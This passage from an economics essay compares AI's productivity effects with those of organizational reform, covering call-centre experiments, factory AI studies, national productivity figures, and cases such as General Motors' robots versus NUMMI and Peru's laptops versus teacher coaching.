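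David reported that growth in motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity between the 1910s and the 1920s. That half also includes the effect of the layout changes that factories were making as they installed more motors.

Some owners had redesigned their factories without electric motors. In the 19th century, slaughterhouses in Cincinnati and Chicago moved carcasses along overhead rails past rows of workers, each of whom made the same few cuts. This worked because the workers used knives, which needed no power from a shaft. A machine shop could not have copied it so easily, because a lathe out of reach of the belts had no power. Compressed air or small gas engines could drive separate machines, but usually at greater cost or inconvenience. So handwork could be reorganized decades before electric drive, while reorganizing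 powered machinery largely depended on the motor. Motors brought only a modest gain to factories that kept their shafts and old layouts.

### The same computers under different managers

Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied about 300 large American firms in a 2002 article on computers and the organization of work. Firms with more computers also tended to have a more skilled staff and to let teams make more of their own decisions. The link between computers and higher output was stronger at firms organized this way, as Milgrom and Roberts's theory of complements would predict. But the researchers measured each firm's organization only once, in the mid-1990s, so they could not rule out that good managers chose both the computers and this way of organizing work.

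In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared American-owned establishments in Britain with those owned by other foreign multinationals, so that both groups operated in the same country and market. The American-owned ones got more output from their computers. When an American multinational took over a British establishment, its computers became more productive, which did not happen after takeovers by other multinationals. Using data from several European countries, Bloom and colleagues traced most of the advantage to the way American firms promoted, rewarded and dismissed people.

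Any of these owners could buy the same computers, so the difference between them was institutional. But the firms being compared all had the technology, so the study is much better evidence of what management added to computers than of what the same management would have achieved with paper files.

### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the J-curve in manufacturing. The four researchers, who include Brynjolfsson, developed the survey questions on AI with the US Census Bureau. Their data predate ChatGPT, so AI here means technologies such as machine vision for quality control or software that forecasts sales. About 23% of plants used some form of it in 2021.

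McElheran and colleagues compared plants in 2021 and found that those with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for size, industry, capital, management and other digital tools. They also followed firms from 2012, when they assume hardly any used AI, to 2017. Firms that took up more AI in those years lost about 2% relative to their own earlier performance.

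Another method gives a productivity loss of 44%. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used about 8% more AI. McElheran and colleagues treat this difference in expertise as unrelated to how well a plant is otherwise run. Because the difference in AI use is small, the method multiplies the productivity gap between the two groups of plants, and any error in it, by a large factor. The researchers apply the result only to plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The losses of 1% to 2% are a safer guide to the typical user.

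The evidence for the upward part of the J-curve is weaker. Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster than others in employment, sales and output per worker. This comparison leaves out firms that closed, which makes AI look better if some of them closed because of the early losses. Firms that were going to grow anyway may also have been quicker to try AI.

At plants at least 25 years old, one standard deviation more AI use lowered a score for structured management by 0.83 standard deviations, again using the expertise comparison. Fewer workers knew the production targets, and workers took less part in reviewing performance figures. Such practices need hardly any technology. McElheran and colleagues cite a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers shared the solutions with everybody in similar jobs. The old plants had therefore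 built organization capital without AI, and some seem to have lost it when they adopted AI.

The researchers estimate that the decline in management explains roughly half of the productivity loss at old plants, based on dividing a loss of 32% by a total loss of 68%. Percentage losses multiply when they occur together, so it makes more sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the share is about a third. Both shares rely on the same uncertain method as the 44%. Under that method, plants without AI also appear to have become more productive when other plants in the same company adopted it, so the company's loss may be smaller than the adopting plant's.

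### What executives credit to AI

Surveys of managers cover newer AI and all industries. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked nearly 750 financial executives, around the end of 2025, how much AI had changed results at their companies. On average, the executives thought it had raised labour productivity by 1.8% that year. But their estimates of AI's effects on revenue and employment imply a smaller gain, about 0.6% in the paper's revised version of May 2026.

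They suspect that revenue lags behind real improvements, as in the J-curve, but the executives may also have been too optimistic. An executive whose company redesigned its sales process around a chatbot would have to guess what the redesign would have achieved without it, and may well credit the chatbot with everything. Asking people directly for AI's effect avoids some statistical problems, but it lets each person choose the baseline.

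Very little of the gain came from capital deepening. Small firms expected to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026 and large firms $258, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Nearly all the gain therefore falls into the residual. Because the residual is calculated from revenue here, it also rises if a company charges its customers more or buys in more of its inputs. The gains were largest at companies that adopted AI to improve their products or reach more customers, while adopting it to cut labour costs had no consistent link with productivity.

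### Does AI create the organization capital?

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, attribute recent productivity gains to organization capital that AI helps to create. This is nearly the opposite of what the study of old factories concluded. They measure AI investment at American public companies by the share of employees with AI skills, and use job descriptions to identify work that builds organization capital.

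Long (2026) summarizes the numbers in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, written for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank. At companies whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than others', total factor productivity grew 7.5 percentage points more from 2018 to 2024, and sales per worker grew 6.2 points more. About 58% of AI jobs build organization capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina, in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, adds that the gains take several years to build up, come mainly from the AI jobs that build organization capital, and are especially strong at companies that had little of it.

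AI's net contribution depends on how much organization capital the companies would have built anyway. Companies can build it without AI, as the old factories did. Even at companies that invest in AI, most of the people who build it probably work in non-AI jobs. Suppose 2 of every 100 employees have AI jobs. At the published rates, about 1 of those 2 builds organization capital, and so do about 30 of the other 98. This counts jobs and ignores how much each one contributes, but the one AI employee would have to contribute more than the other 30 combined to create most of the total.

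The large gains at companies with little organization capital could be evidence for the effect of AI or of institutional change. These companies had the most to gain from any serious effort to write down what they knew and improve their processes, with or without AI, but they had not made that effort despite having years to do so. AI may have given them the reason or the budget. In that case, the gain is in one sense due to AI, but it was possible because the companies had neglected this work earlier.

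The timing of the recent productivity gains suggests that AI itself contributed more than organizational change did. Roughly half of AI jobs already involved building organization capital in 2010, yet Babina and colleagues find no link between AI investment and productivity growth in the decade before the gains. If hiring people to improve routines were enough by itself, some gain should have appeared earlier. Better AI could explain the later gains, although a long J-curve could too.

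Long does not compare these companies with others that hired equally capable people to improve their systems and processes but gave them no AI. If those companies gained as much per hire, the gains would come from organization capital, whether or not a company used AI to build it. Long reports that acquisitions, offshoring and earlier productivity trends do not explain the results, but an ambitious new chief executive could still have brought in both AI and better management. The 7.5 points are therefore best treated as a gross benefit of AI staff and the routines they built, and AI's net contribution is probably smaller.

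The conflict with McElheran's findings on factories is less severe than it looks. In a 2026 review with the same title as her summary, Babina warns that different measures of AI capture different things, such as building AI capability in-house or buying it from outside. A company that hires AI specialists to write down what its staff know does something different from an old plant that installs a forecasting system and stops its team meetings. Most companies in Baslandze's survey mainly pay for subscriptions and services, and may not resemble either.

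### The latest national figures

Labour productivity in the United States has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it rose by 2.4%, though output per hour in manufacturing fell by 0.1%.

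*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, breaks down the growth by source. Total factor productivity in the table is what remains after subtracting investment, changes in workers' skill and experience, and utilization, which is how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

| Business sector, growth per year | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
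|---|---|---|
| **1996–2004** | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| **2005–2022** | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| **2023 to mid-2026** | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2022, but the residual accounts for only 0.2 points of that. In the 1996–2004 boom, the residual was by far the largest part.

Measured productivity can rise simply because businesses use their people and equipment more intensively. A restaurant with the same cooks and ovens produces more meals on a busy night, though nobody has learned to cook better. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates this change in utilization for the whole business sector and adjusts for it. Total factor productivity rose by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026 before the adjustment, but fell by 0.42% after it. Labour productivity grew by about 2.0% in the same period. Higher utilization added about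 1.5 percentage points to that growth, extra capital and changes in the workforce added about 0.9, and the fall in adjusted total factor productivity subtracted 0.4.

Four quarters are a short period, and the adjustment is an estimate. Even the adjusted residual doesn't measure technology alone, because the bank doesn't correct the quarterly series for monopoly pricing or for the movement of work between more and less efficient firms. With railroads, such movement may have been worth more than the direct saving.

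AI could contribute to any of these numbers. Data centres and chips count as capital, so the investment boom can raise labour productivity before the companies that use AI have gained anything. Those companies' gains would mostly appear in the residual, along with the gains from any reorganization, whether or not AI prompted it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that the American national accounts have no line for AI. Its indirect estimates suggest that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results depend on how the model is specified.

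Comparing industries helps a little. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Li's estimates of each industry's contribution to national growth are less encouraging. Of the four industries that use AI most, only professional services contributed noticeably more in 2024–25 than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education did not. An industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth, which may explain part of the disagreement.

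Economists at the Federal Reserve Board think AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, as reported by the Chinese outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Labour productivity rose by roughly 14% over that period, so on his guess AI accounts for about a thirtieth of the rise. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that he sees no AI miracle in the figures.

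Weak growth in total factor productivity does not rule out later gains from AI. In the 1990s, labour productivity also pulled ahead of total factor productivity before the boom became clear. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a statistical model to both series and puts the probability that the United States has entered a period of high growth at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the same model would have given similarly mixed results.

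But the J-curve can fit almost any national productivity figure, because economists could read a fall in the residual as the dip and a rise as the recovery. A stricter test would need figures on how much each industry spends on reorganizing around AI, so that economists could check whether productivity in the industries that spend the most falls at first and later rises the most. It would also need a group of industries that spent as much on reorganizing without AI, because their productivity should follow a J-curve too.

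## Field experiments on AI and on management in similar work

National figures combine the effects of AI with those of everything else that changed in the same years, but an experiment inside a firm can change one thing at a time. Call centres are unusually well suited to such experiments because hundreds of people do the same job, each takes whichever customer comes next, and the firm already records the results. Economists have used them to study both AI and reorganization without AI.

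### Sales agents who compared notes

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, describe an experiment at a company whose agents sell television, phone and internet packages to callers from across the United States. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

For four weeks in the summer of 2017, the researchers gave each of 653 agents a randomly chosen partner. They also randomly assigned the agents' 52 managers, along with their teams, to four groups. Pairs in the control group saw only a public score of their joint progress. In the meetings group, agents filled in a worksheet about their difficult calls, asked their partner for advice and wrote it down. Pairs who handed in their worksheets got a free lunch together. Pairs in the incentives group competed for prizes worth about $50. The fourth group had both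 the meetings and the prizes.

Revenue per call started at about $61. It rose by about $15 with the meetings and $11 with the prizes, but did not change in the control group or in a distant office whose staff did not know about the experiment. The January 2020 draft reports increases of 24% and 13%, while the published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports a gain of more than 15% from the meetings.

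The gain from the prizes disappeared as soon as the prizes stopped, but the gain from the meetings lasted at least 20 more weeks, which suggests that agents had learned something and were not just trying harder. Weak sellers with strong partners improved most, and strong sellers with weak partners did no worse than before. Gains lasted best among agents whose worksheets recorded techniques, such as how to pitch a bundle, and not just encouragement.

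The meetings cost about $7 a head for lunch and brought in an extra $580 to $720 per agent per week, yet the company had never tried them before. Its sales team leaders had expected joint incentives to work, and one agent told the researchers that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from asking colleagues for help. Someone forecasting in 2016 what the company would do without new technology would probably have left out the meetings.

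Another experiment in a sales call centre supports this result. In *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, mentors met less experienced colleagues for half an hour a week for four weeks. When the programme was compulsory, it raised a combined measure of output by about 0.145 standard deviations.

### Support agents with an AI assistant

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large seller of business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines. From late 2020 the company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

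The supplier had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The assistant was therefore partly a way to pass on the best agents' methods, like the meetings at the sales company.

Agents got access to the tool at different times because only two people were available to train them. Managers decided the order, so access was not random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in each agent's results with changes in other agents' results over the same months. When they adjusted only for month and location, agents with AI resolved 24% more issues an hour. When they also adjusted for differences between individual agents and for growing experience, the gain was 15%. More than a third of the first estimate was due to which agents had the tool and how experienced they were.

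A randomized trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), supports the direction of the result. Customer service agents with an AI assistant finished chats faster and got better customer ratings than agents without one. The agents with the lowest ratings beforehand improved most in service quality.

At the software company too, AI mainly helped the weaker agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with AI and two months' experience did as well as agents without AI who had more than six months' experience.

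Some of the gain seems to have come from learning. When the AI broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. The evidence is limited, since breakdowns were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual.

Agents without AI already had a weekly feedback session with their manager. But managers saw only a small fraction of the chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that managers often just pointed out a poor figure, such as slow handling, without explaining how to improve it. The 15% gain from AI is therefore relative to rather weak coaching, and better coaching might have produced part of it.

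### Why the two results cannot be subtracted

| | Structured meetings | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Selling by phone | Technical support by chat |
| **Agents** | 653 in two offices | 5,172, of whom 1,636 got the AI |
| **Who got it** | Drawn by lot, manager by manager | Managers chose, in stages |
| **Compared with** | A partner and a public score | Weekly coaching without AI |
| **Outcome** | Revenue per call | Issues resolved per hour |
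| **Average gain** | More than 15% | 15% |
| **Who gained most** | Weak sellers with strong partners | New and less skilled agents |
| **Without further support** | Gain lasted at least 20 weeks | Chats still faster during breakdowns |

The similar percentages do not show that meetings would have made the AI unnecessary, because the meetings raised revenue per call by 15%, while the AI raised problems solved per hour by 15%. An agent can raise revenue by persuading the same caller to buy more, and some of those sales may be taken from other companies, in which case society gains less than the firm does. The two changes also required different resources. The meetings took some of the agents' time and a few sandwiches, while the AI required three hours of training per agent and a licence, whose price the study does not report.

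Even if both experiments had taken place in the same firm, subtracting one gain from the other would give Y(1,0) − Y(0,1), not what AI adds in a firm that already holds the meetings.

AI and meetings are probably substitutes in this kind of work, because both pass on what the best agents know. Similarly, in the sales experiment, prizes raised revenue per call by 13% on their own but added only about 1% to the effect of the meetings.

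AI would probably still add something. At the software company, it saved the most time on moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. A randomly chosen partner may never have seen a rare problem, but the AI was trained on chats from many agents.

### Management advice in Indian textile mills

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested a much broader reorganization in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The experiment began in 2008 at large weaving firms near Mumbai, where many plants kept poor records of defects and stock. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants. At 14 of them, chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help managers introduce routines from a list of 38, such as recording every defect and maintaining the looms on a schedule. The other six plants were the control group.

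Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got the full advice, mainly because they made fewer defective goods, ran more efficiently and held less stock. An earlier draft put the gain at 11%, which gives some idea of how uncertain an estimate from 20 plants is. The firms got the advice for free, so their gain doesn't account for the cost of providing it.

The researchers returned in 2017 and published the results as *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked the time for them. But they still used clearly more of the practices than the control plants did, and the firms had copied many of the practices to their other plants.

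Reorganization alone can therefore produce large gains, and some of the changes can last for most of a decade. Companies that were already better run than these mills would probably gain less from the same advice. The mills' owners had years to make the changes but did not, often because they had never heard of the practices or doubted they would be profitable, so it is hard to assume that the 17% gain would have happened anyway.

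The experiment wasn't entirely free of technology either, because the treated plants began to use computers more to analyse the data their new routines produced. Here the reorganization led to more use of technology, which reverses the order in the view that AI gives managers a reason to reform.

### Startups that learned to reorganize around AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 startups in an online training programme. Those taught how other firms had reorganized their work around AI found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was about the same.

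All the startups, including those in the control group, received credits to pay for AI, access to leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, puts the credits at about $25,000 per startup and the training at three hours a week. The two groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The treated startups studied firms that had rebuilt their work around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after, while the control startups studied general business methods, such as how to define a customer and test an idea.

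| | General business workshops | Reorganization without AI | Reorganization around AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI tools or training** | Not tested | Not tested | Hardly possible |
| **AI tools and training** | Control group | Not tested | Treated group |

The trial therefore measures how advice about reorganizing around AI affects startups that already have AI. Kim, Kim and Koning nevertheless conclude that it is causal evidence that AI improves firms' performance. Their reasoning is plausible, because the workshops led startups to use AI more and the startups' revenue then grew. But this would show that AI caused the growth only if the workshops did not raise revenue in any other way.

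The case studies may well have taught startups practices that don't require AI. One case study in Nielsen's account is about Ranger, which began by selling software testing as a manual service. Its founder learned which steps were routine, automated those with AI and put off raising capital. A startup could copy the manual service and the late fundraising without AI, and such copying might explain part of the fall in demand for capital. Encouragement may have mattered as well as information. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) wrote in the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, that it would vary both knowledge of AI and encouragement to use it.

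Nielsen claims that the control group did not benefit from AI. The trial can't show that either, since no group worked without AI. Perhaps AI helped the control group a great deal and the workshops helped the treated group even more.

Researchers could have calculated AI's net contribution if one group had received advice on reorganization but no AI. Suppose the control group's revenue is 100 and the treated group's is 190. If reorganized startups without AI had earned 150, AI's net contribution would be 40. If they had earned 60, because they could not build their products fast enough, it would be 130. The published results are compatible with either figure.

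Another useful comparison group would have AI tools and workshops on ordinary reorganization, such as removing handovers between staff. If that group had done as well as the treated one, the advice about AI would have been unnecessary. This group would be easier to organize than one without AI, because few founders today would agree to work without it.

The results may not apply to larger firms. The median startup had a team of four, so it had few established routines to change. The gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a typical one may have gained much less than the average.

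### More code than releases

Kim, Kim and Koning argue that speeding up single tasks does little for a firm if other steps hold it back. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in software. In an observational study, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year. They estimate that tools like the early Copilot increased commits by about 40%. Cui and colleagues' randomized trials found a 26% increase, so the matched estimates may be somewhat high, although the tr 
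estimate was imprecise and measured pull requests rather than commits.

The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing software. For developers who adopted all three generations of tools, lines of code rose to about 17 times the level without them, commits to 2.8 times (the 180% rise), pull requests to 2.5 times, projects to 1.5 times and releases to only 1.3 times.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. With a term added for reform, the output of one stage relative to its old level is

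G = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ) · B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the factor by which AI increases the work arriving from the previous stage, and B is the factor by which reform makes the reviewers more effective. The weight θ measures how much the stage depends on arriving work, and σ measures how easily arriving work can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3.

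Suppose that θ is one half, that AI multiplies the arriving work by 2.8, and that a better review process makes reviewers 1.5 times as effective. If output was 100 at first, the model gives these results:

| | Old review process | Better review process |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 100 | 116 |
| **With AI** | 124 | 180 |

AI adds 24 under the old process and 64 under the better one, so AI and reform are strong complements here. With the old process, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. The figures for θ and the reform are invented, but the two are complements because σ is low. Call centres probably differ because AI and the meetings both supply knowledge there. In software, AI supplies code, and a better review process helps people deal with it.

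The small rise in releases has possible explanations besides the model's. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience, so developers may have run short of ideas worth releasing, and a better review process would not help with that. The study did not randomize changes to the review process, which would have tested the model's explanation directly. AI could also remove the review bottleneck by doing more of the reviewing, as it already does at the company He and colleagues studied.

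### A trial that would separate AI from reorganization

Replacing the prizes in Sandvik and colleagues' experiment with an AI assistant would be enough to make it a suitable trial. A call centre would have four groups of teams: one with AI only, one with structured meetings only, one with both, and one with neither. A call centre is a practical place for this because the employer controls the software and can still keep a group without AI, which has become difficult with programmers.

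The trial should assign whole teams randomly. If it assigned individuals, agents with AI could pass its suggestions on to colleagues without it, which would make AI look less useful than it is. All groups should get equal hours of training and attention. To make the comparison fair, the meetings group should also get a budget equal to the cost of the AI for coaching or time away from the phones.

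Some reorganizations make sense only with AI, such as letting it answer simple questions and sending the rest to specialists. A fifth group could try one of these. Comparing that group with the one that has AI and ordinary meetings would show whether a redesign around AI improves results more than a reform any call centre could carry out.

The main outcome should be the number of problems permanently solved per dollar of total cost, because the number of chats could rise even if customers keep returning with the same problem. The trial should last at least a year so that an early dip in productivity does not determine the result. The company could then withdraw the AI from some teams and the meetings from others for a few weeks to see how much the agents had learned.

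Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% level. To measure what AI adds to teams that already hold the meetings, they would need about 1,570 agents across the four main groups if agents' results were independent. But teammates tend to have similar results, and with 13 agents per team and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number rises to about 2,500 agents in 193 teams. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take twice as many, about 5,000. Records of each agent's earlier results would reduce these numbers. The company in Sandvik's study was too small for such a trial, but the one that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had enough agents.

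These groups would show what a reform achieves once a company carries it out, but not whether AI makes companies more likely to reform. To test that, the researchers could offer the meetings to more teams, half of them with AI, and let the managers decide whether to hold the meetings. If managers with AI chose to hold them more often, part of what the meetings achieved would be due to AI.

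## Technology bought in place of reform: failures and successes

Technology substitution means buying technology in place of an institutional reform meant to solve the same problem. Some organizations do this because the reform looks slow, unpopular or uncertain. Few test the technology and the reform side by side before choosing. Substitution can be sensible, because a technology with a smaller gain may be worth more than a reform that will probably never go ahead.

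Past cases can help us judge such choices if the technology and the reform addressed the same problem, people already knew about the reform, and somebody measured the results of both. If nobody measured the reform's results, a failed purchase shows only that the technology disappointed, and the reform might have disappointed too. Few of the famous cases meet all three conditions.

### Robots at General Motors

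In the early 1980s General Motors was losing customers to Japanese companies that built better cars in fewer hours. Its chairman, Roger Smith, relied heavily on automation to catch up. Robots were part of the roughly $80 billion that Milgrom and Roberts say the company spent on equipment that decade. Its showcase plant, Hamtramck in Detroit, opened in 1985 with about 260 robots, and newspapers reported that some of them painted one another instead of the cars.

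General Motors was testing the alternative at the same time. In 1982 it closed its plant in Fremont, California, which was notorious for strikes and absenteeism. Two years later the plant reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, which managed the plant. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* explains that Japanese carmakers were opening American plants to defuse trade conflicts, and that nobody knew whether their production system would work there. About 85% of NUMMI's first production workers came from the old plant, and they kept the same union. Toyota added a stamping shop and some welding robots, but the plant was much less automated than General Motors' newest ones.

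The largest changes were in management. Small teams rotated jobs and wrote their own work instructions, and any worker could stop the line to deal with a defect. According to Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), supervisors learned to look for the cause of a problem instead of someone to blame. Absenteeism fell from about 20% to 3 or 4%.

In 1986 John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared four car plants (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). The table shows the gross hours of work per car at each plant.

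| Plant | Managed by | Hours per car |
|---|---|---|
| **Fremont, 1978** | General Motors | 43 |
| **Framingham, 1986** | General Motors | 41 |
| **NUMMI, 1986** | Toyota | 21 |
| **Takaoka, Japan, 1986** | Toyota | 18 |

NUMMI needed about half as many hours to assemble a car as the old Fremont plant, with largely the same workforce. When the MIT researchers adjusted for differences in the cars and in the tasks each plant performed, the 1986 figures fell to about 31 hours at Framingham, 19 at NUMMI and 16 at Takaoka. Krafcik then compared many more plants in *Triumph of the Lean Production System*, the 1988 article that, according to Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013), introduced the term "lean production". He found that a plant's performance was related to its parent company and management policy, but not to its level of technology.

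Later research by the same MIT programme was more favourable to automation. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos estimated that automation accounted for about a third of the differences in productivity between plants. Robots could therefore save labour, but productivity still varied greatly among plants with similar equipment.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Toyota chose whom to hire, and the applicants had seen their plant close, so they had good reason to cooperate. NUMMI began with a single model that Toyota had designed to be easy to build, which helps explain its low gross hours. Krafcik had worked as an engineer at NUMMI. But after the adjustment, NUMMI still needed about 12 fewer hours per car than Framingham, and these factors probably don't explain most of that gap.

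Other reorganizations did not do as well. At Uddevalla in Sweden, Volvo had small teams build whole cars. In *Point/Counterpoint*, an MIT Sloan Management Review debate about the two plants, a critic of NUMMI's admirers quotes the researchers Paul Adler and Robert Cole as concluding that Uddevalla came nowhere near NUMMI's productivity or quality. A company that chose to reorganize instead of buying robots could still have done it the wrong way.

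General Motors must have known about the alternative. According to Cusumano's *Manufacturing Innovation*, Toyota had been more productive than American carmakers since the 1960s, and from 1984 General Motors owned half of the NUMMI plant, where it could watch Toyota's system at work. Yet it took many years to spread the methods to its other plants. It tried some of them at Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, where managers and workers resisted, and closed that plant in 1992. Reform produced a very large gain at NUMMI, but General Motors was much less likely to achieve that gain across the company under its existing managers. Nobody measured how General Motors' robots would have performed under Toyota's managers, so the case cannot show what automation adds to a well-run plant.

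### Laptops in Peruvian schools

One Laptop per Child was an American initiative to give children in poor countries a cheap, sturdy laptop and let them learn largely by exploring it. Peru became its largest customer, buying about 902,000 laptops at around $200 each. At the time, its government spent about $438 a year on each primary school pupil.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomized trial in 319 rural primary schools. After about 15 months, schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the control group. In the previous week, 82% of pupils in the programme had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the control group. But the effect on average scores in mathematics and language was 0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.055.

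The laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but little of the software was directly linked to the curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about what to use for which lesson. Attendance, homework and reading habits did not change. Pupils with laptops scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher on tests of general cognitive skills, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

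*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed another 531 rural schools from the original lottery for up to ten years to test whether schools needed more time to learn how to use the laptops. Second-grade scores from 2009 to 2016 showed no improvement, and the estimates rule out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by about one percentage point. The final version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), finds no significant effect on completing primary or secondary school or on entering university.

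A survey of 140 of these schools in 2013 helps to explain why. Teachers in the programme were much more likely to have had training, but their digital skills were no better than other teachers', and they used computers in class for less than one extra hour a week. Pupils became better at using this particular laptop, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but showed no clear gain in general cognitive skills, so the earlier hint of such a gain was not confirmed. Control schools gradually received some laptops too, which would dilute any effect, but *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), a summary by the researchers, reports similar results for older pupils and earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

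Peru launched a teacher coaching programme in 2008, the same year as the laptops. In rural schools where one teacher teaches several grades at once, a coach visits each teacher nine times a year, watches a lesson and gives advice, according to the World Bank's *Acompanamiento Pedagogico Multigrado (APM)*. When the government expanded the programme in 2016, it chose schools by lottery from a pool of 6,218. *Can teaching be taught?* (Castro, Glewwe and colleagues, 2025) estimates the programme's effects using the same national second-grade exam as the laptop study.

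| | Laptops | Teacher coaching |
|---|---|---|
| **Schools in the lottery** | 531 | 6,218 |
| **Mathematics** | No significant effect; gains above 0.05 ruled out | +0.106 after one year |
| **Reading** | No significant effect; gains above 0.03 ruled out | +0.075 after one year |
| **Approximate cost** | $200 per pupil, plus training and repairs | $3,000 per teacher per year |

Coaching teachers raised pupils' learning by the equivalent of about 0.20 years of schooling in mathematics and 0.15 in reading (Glewwe 2024, *Teaching Coaching Can Increase Teachers’ Pedagogical Skills and Student Learning*). The gains would probably have been larger if fewer teachers had changed schools. For a pupil whose teachers had coaching in all three years, the estimated gains are 0.18 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.16 in reading.

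Coaching costs roughly $150 per pupil per year if each teacher has about 20 pupils, as in the laptop study, so the price of a laptop would pay for about 16 months of coaching for one pupil. The 902,000 laptops cost about as much as five years of coaching for 12,000 teachers, roughly the number in the programme. Glewwe warns that good coaches may be scarce and that other programmes might raise scores for less money. In *Tailoring Instruction to Improve Skills in Preschools*, Gallego, Näslund-Hadley and Alfonso tested one candidate, a preschool mathematics programme in Peru in which teachers adapted lessons to each child. The gains were still visible a year after the programme ended.

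This is the most informative of the three failures, because the laptops and the coaching shared an aim and were tested in similar schools with the same exam. However, the trials were separate and took place in different years, and Peru never formally chose between the two. The laptops also had aims that exams do not measure, such as familiarity with computers. But for reading and mathematics, the evidence clearly favours coaching.

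### Electronic health records in the United States

In 2005 researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, estimated that electronic medical records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005), in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, used models to extrapolate from the limited evidence then available. They made a separate comparison with other industries, considering productivity gains of 1.5% a year, the rate in retail, and 4%, half the rate in telecommunications, according to PSQH's *Health IT & Quality*. Hospitals and doctors would spend about $7.6 billion a year over 15 years to install the systems, Nextgov reported in *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005). The study's sponsors included Cerner, which supplied such systems, and General Electric's health business, according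 to Health Imaging.

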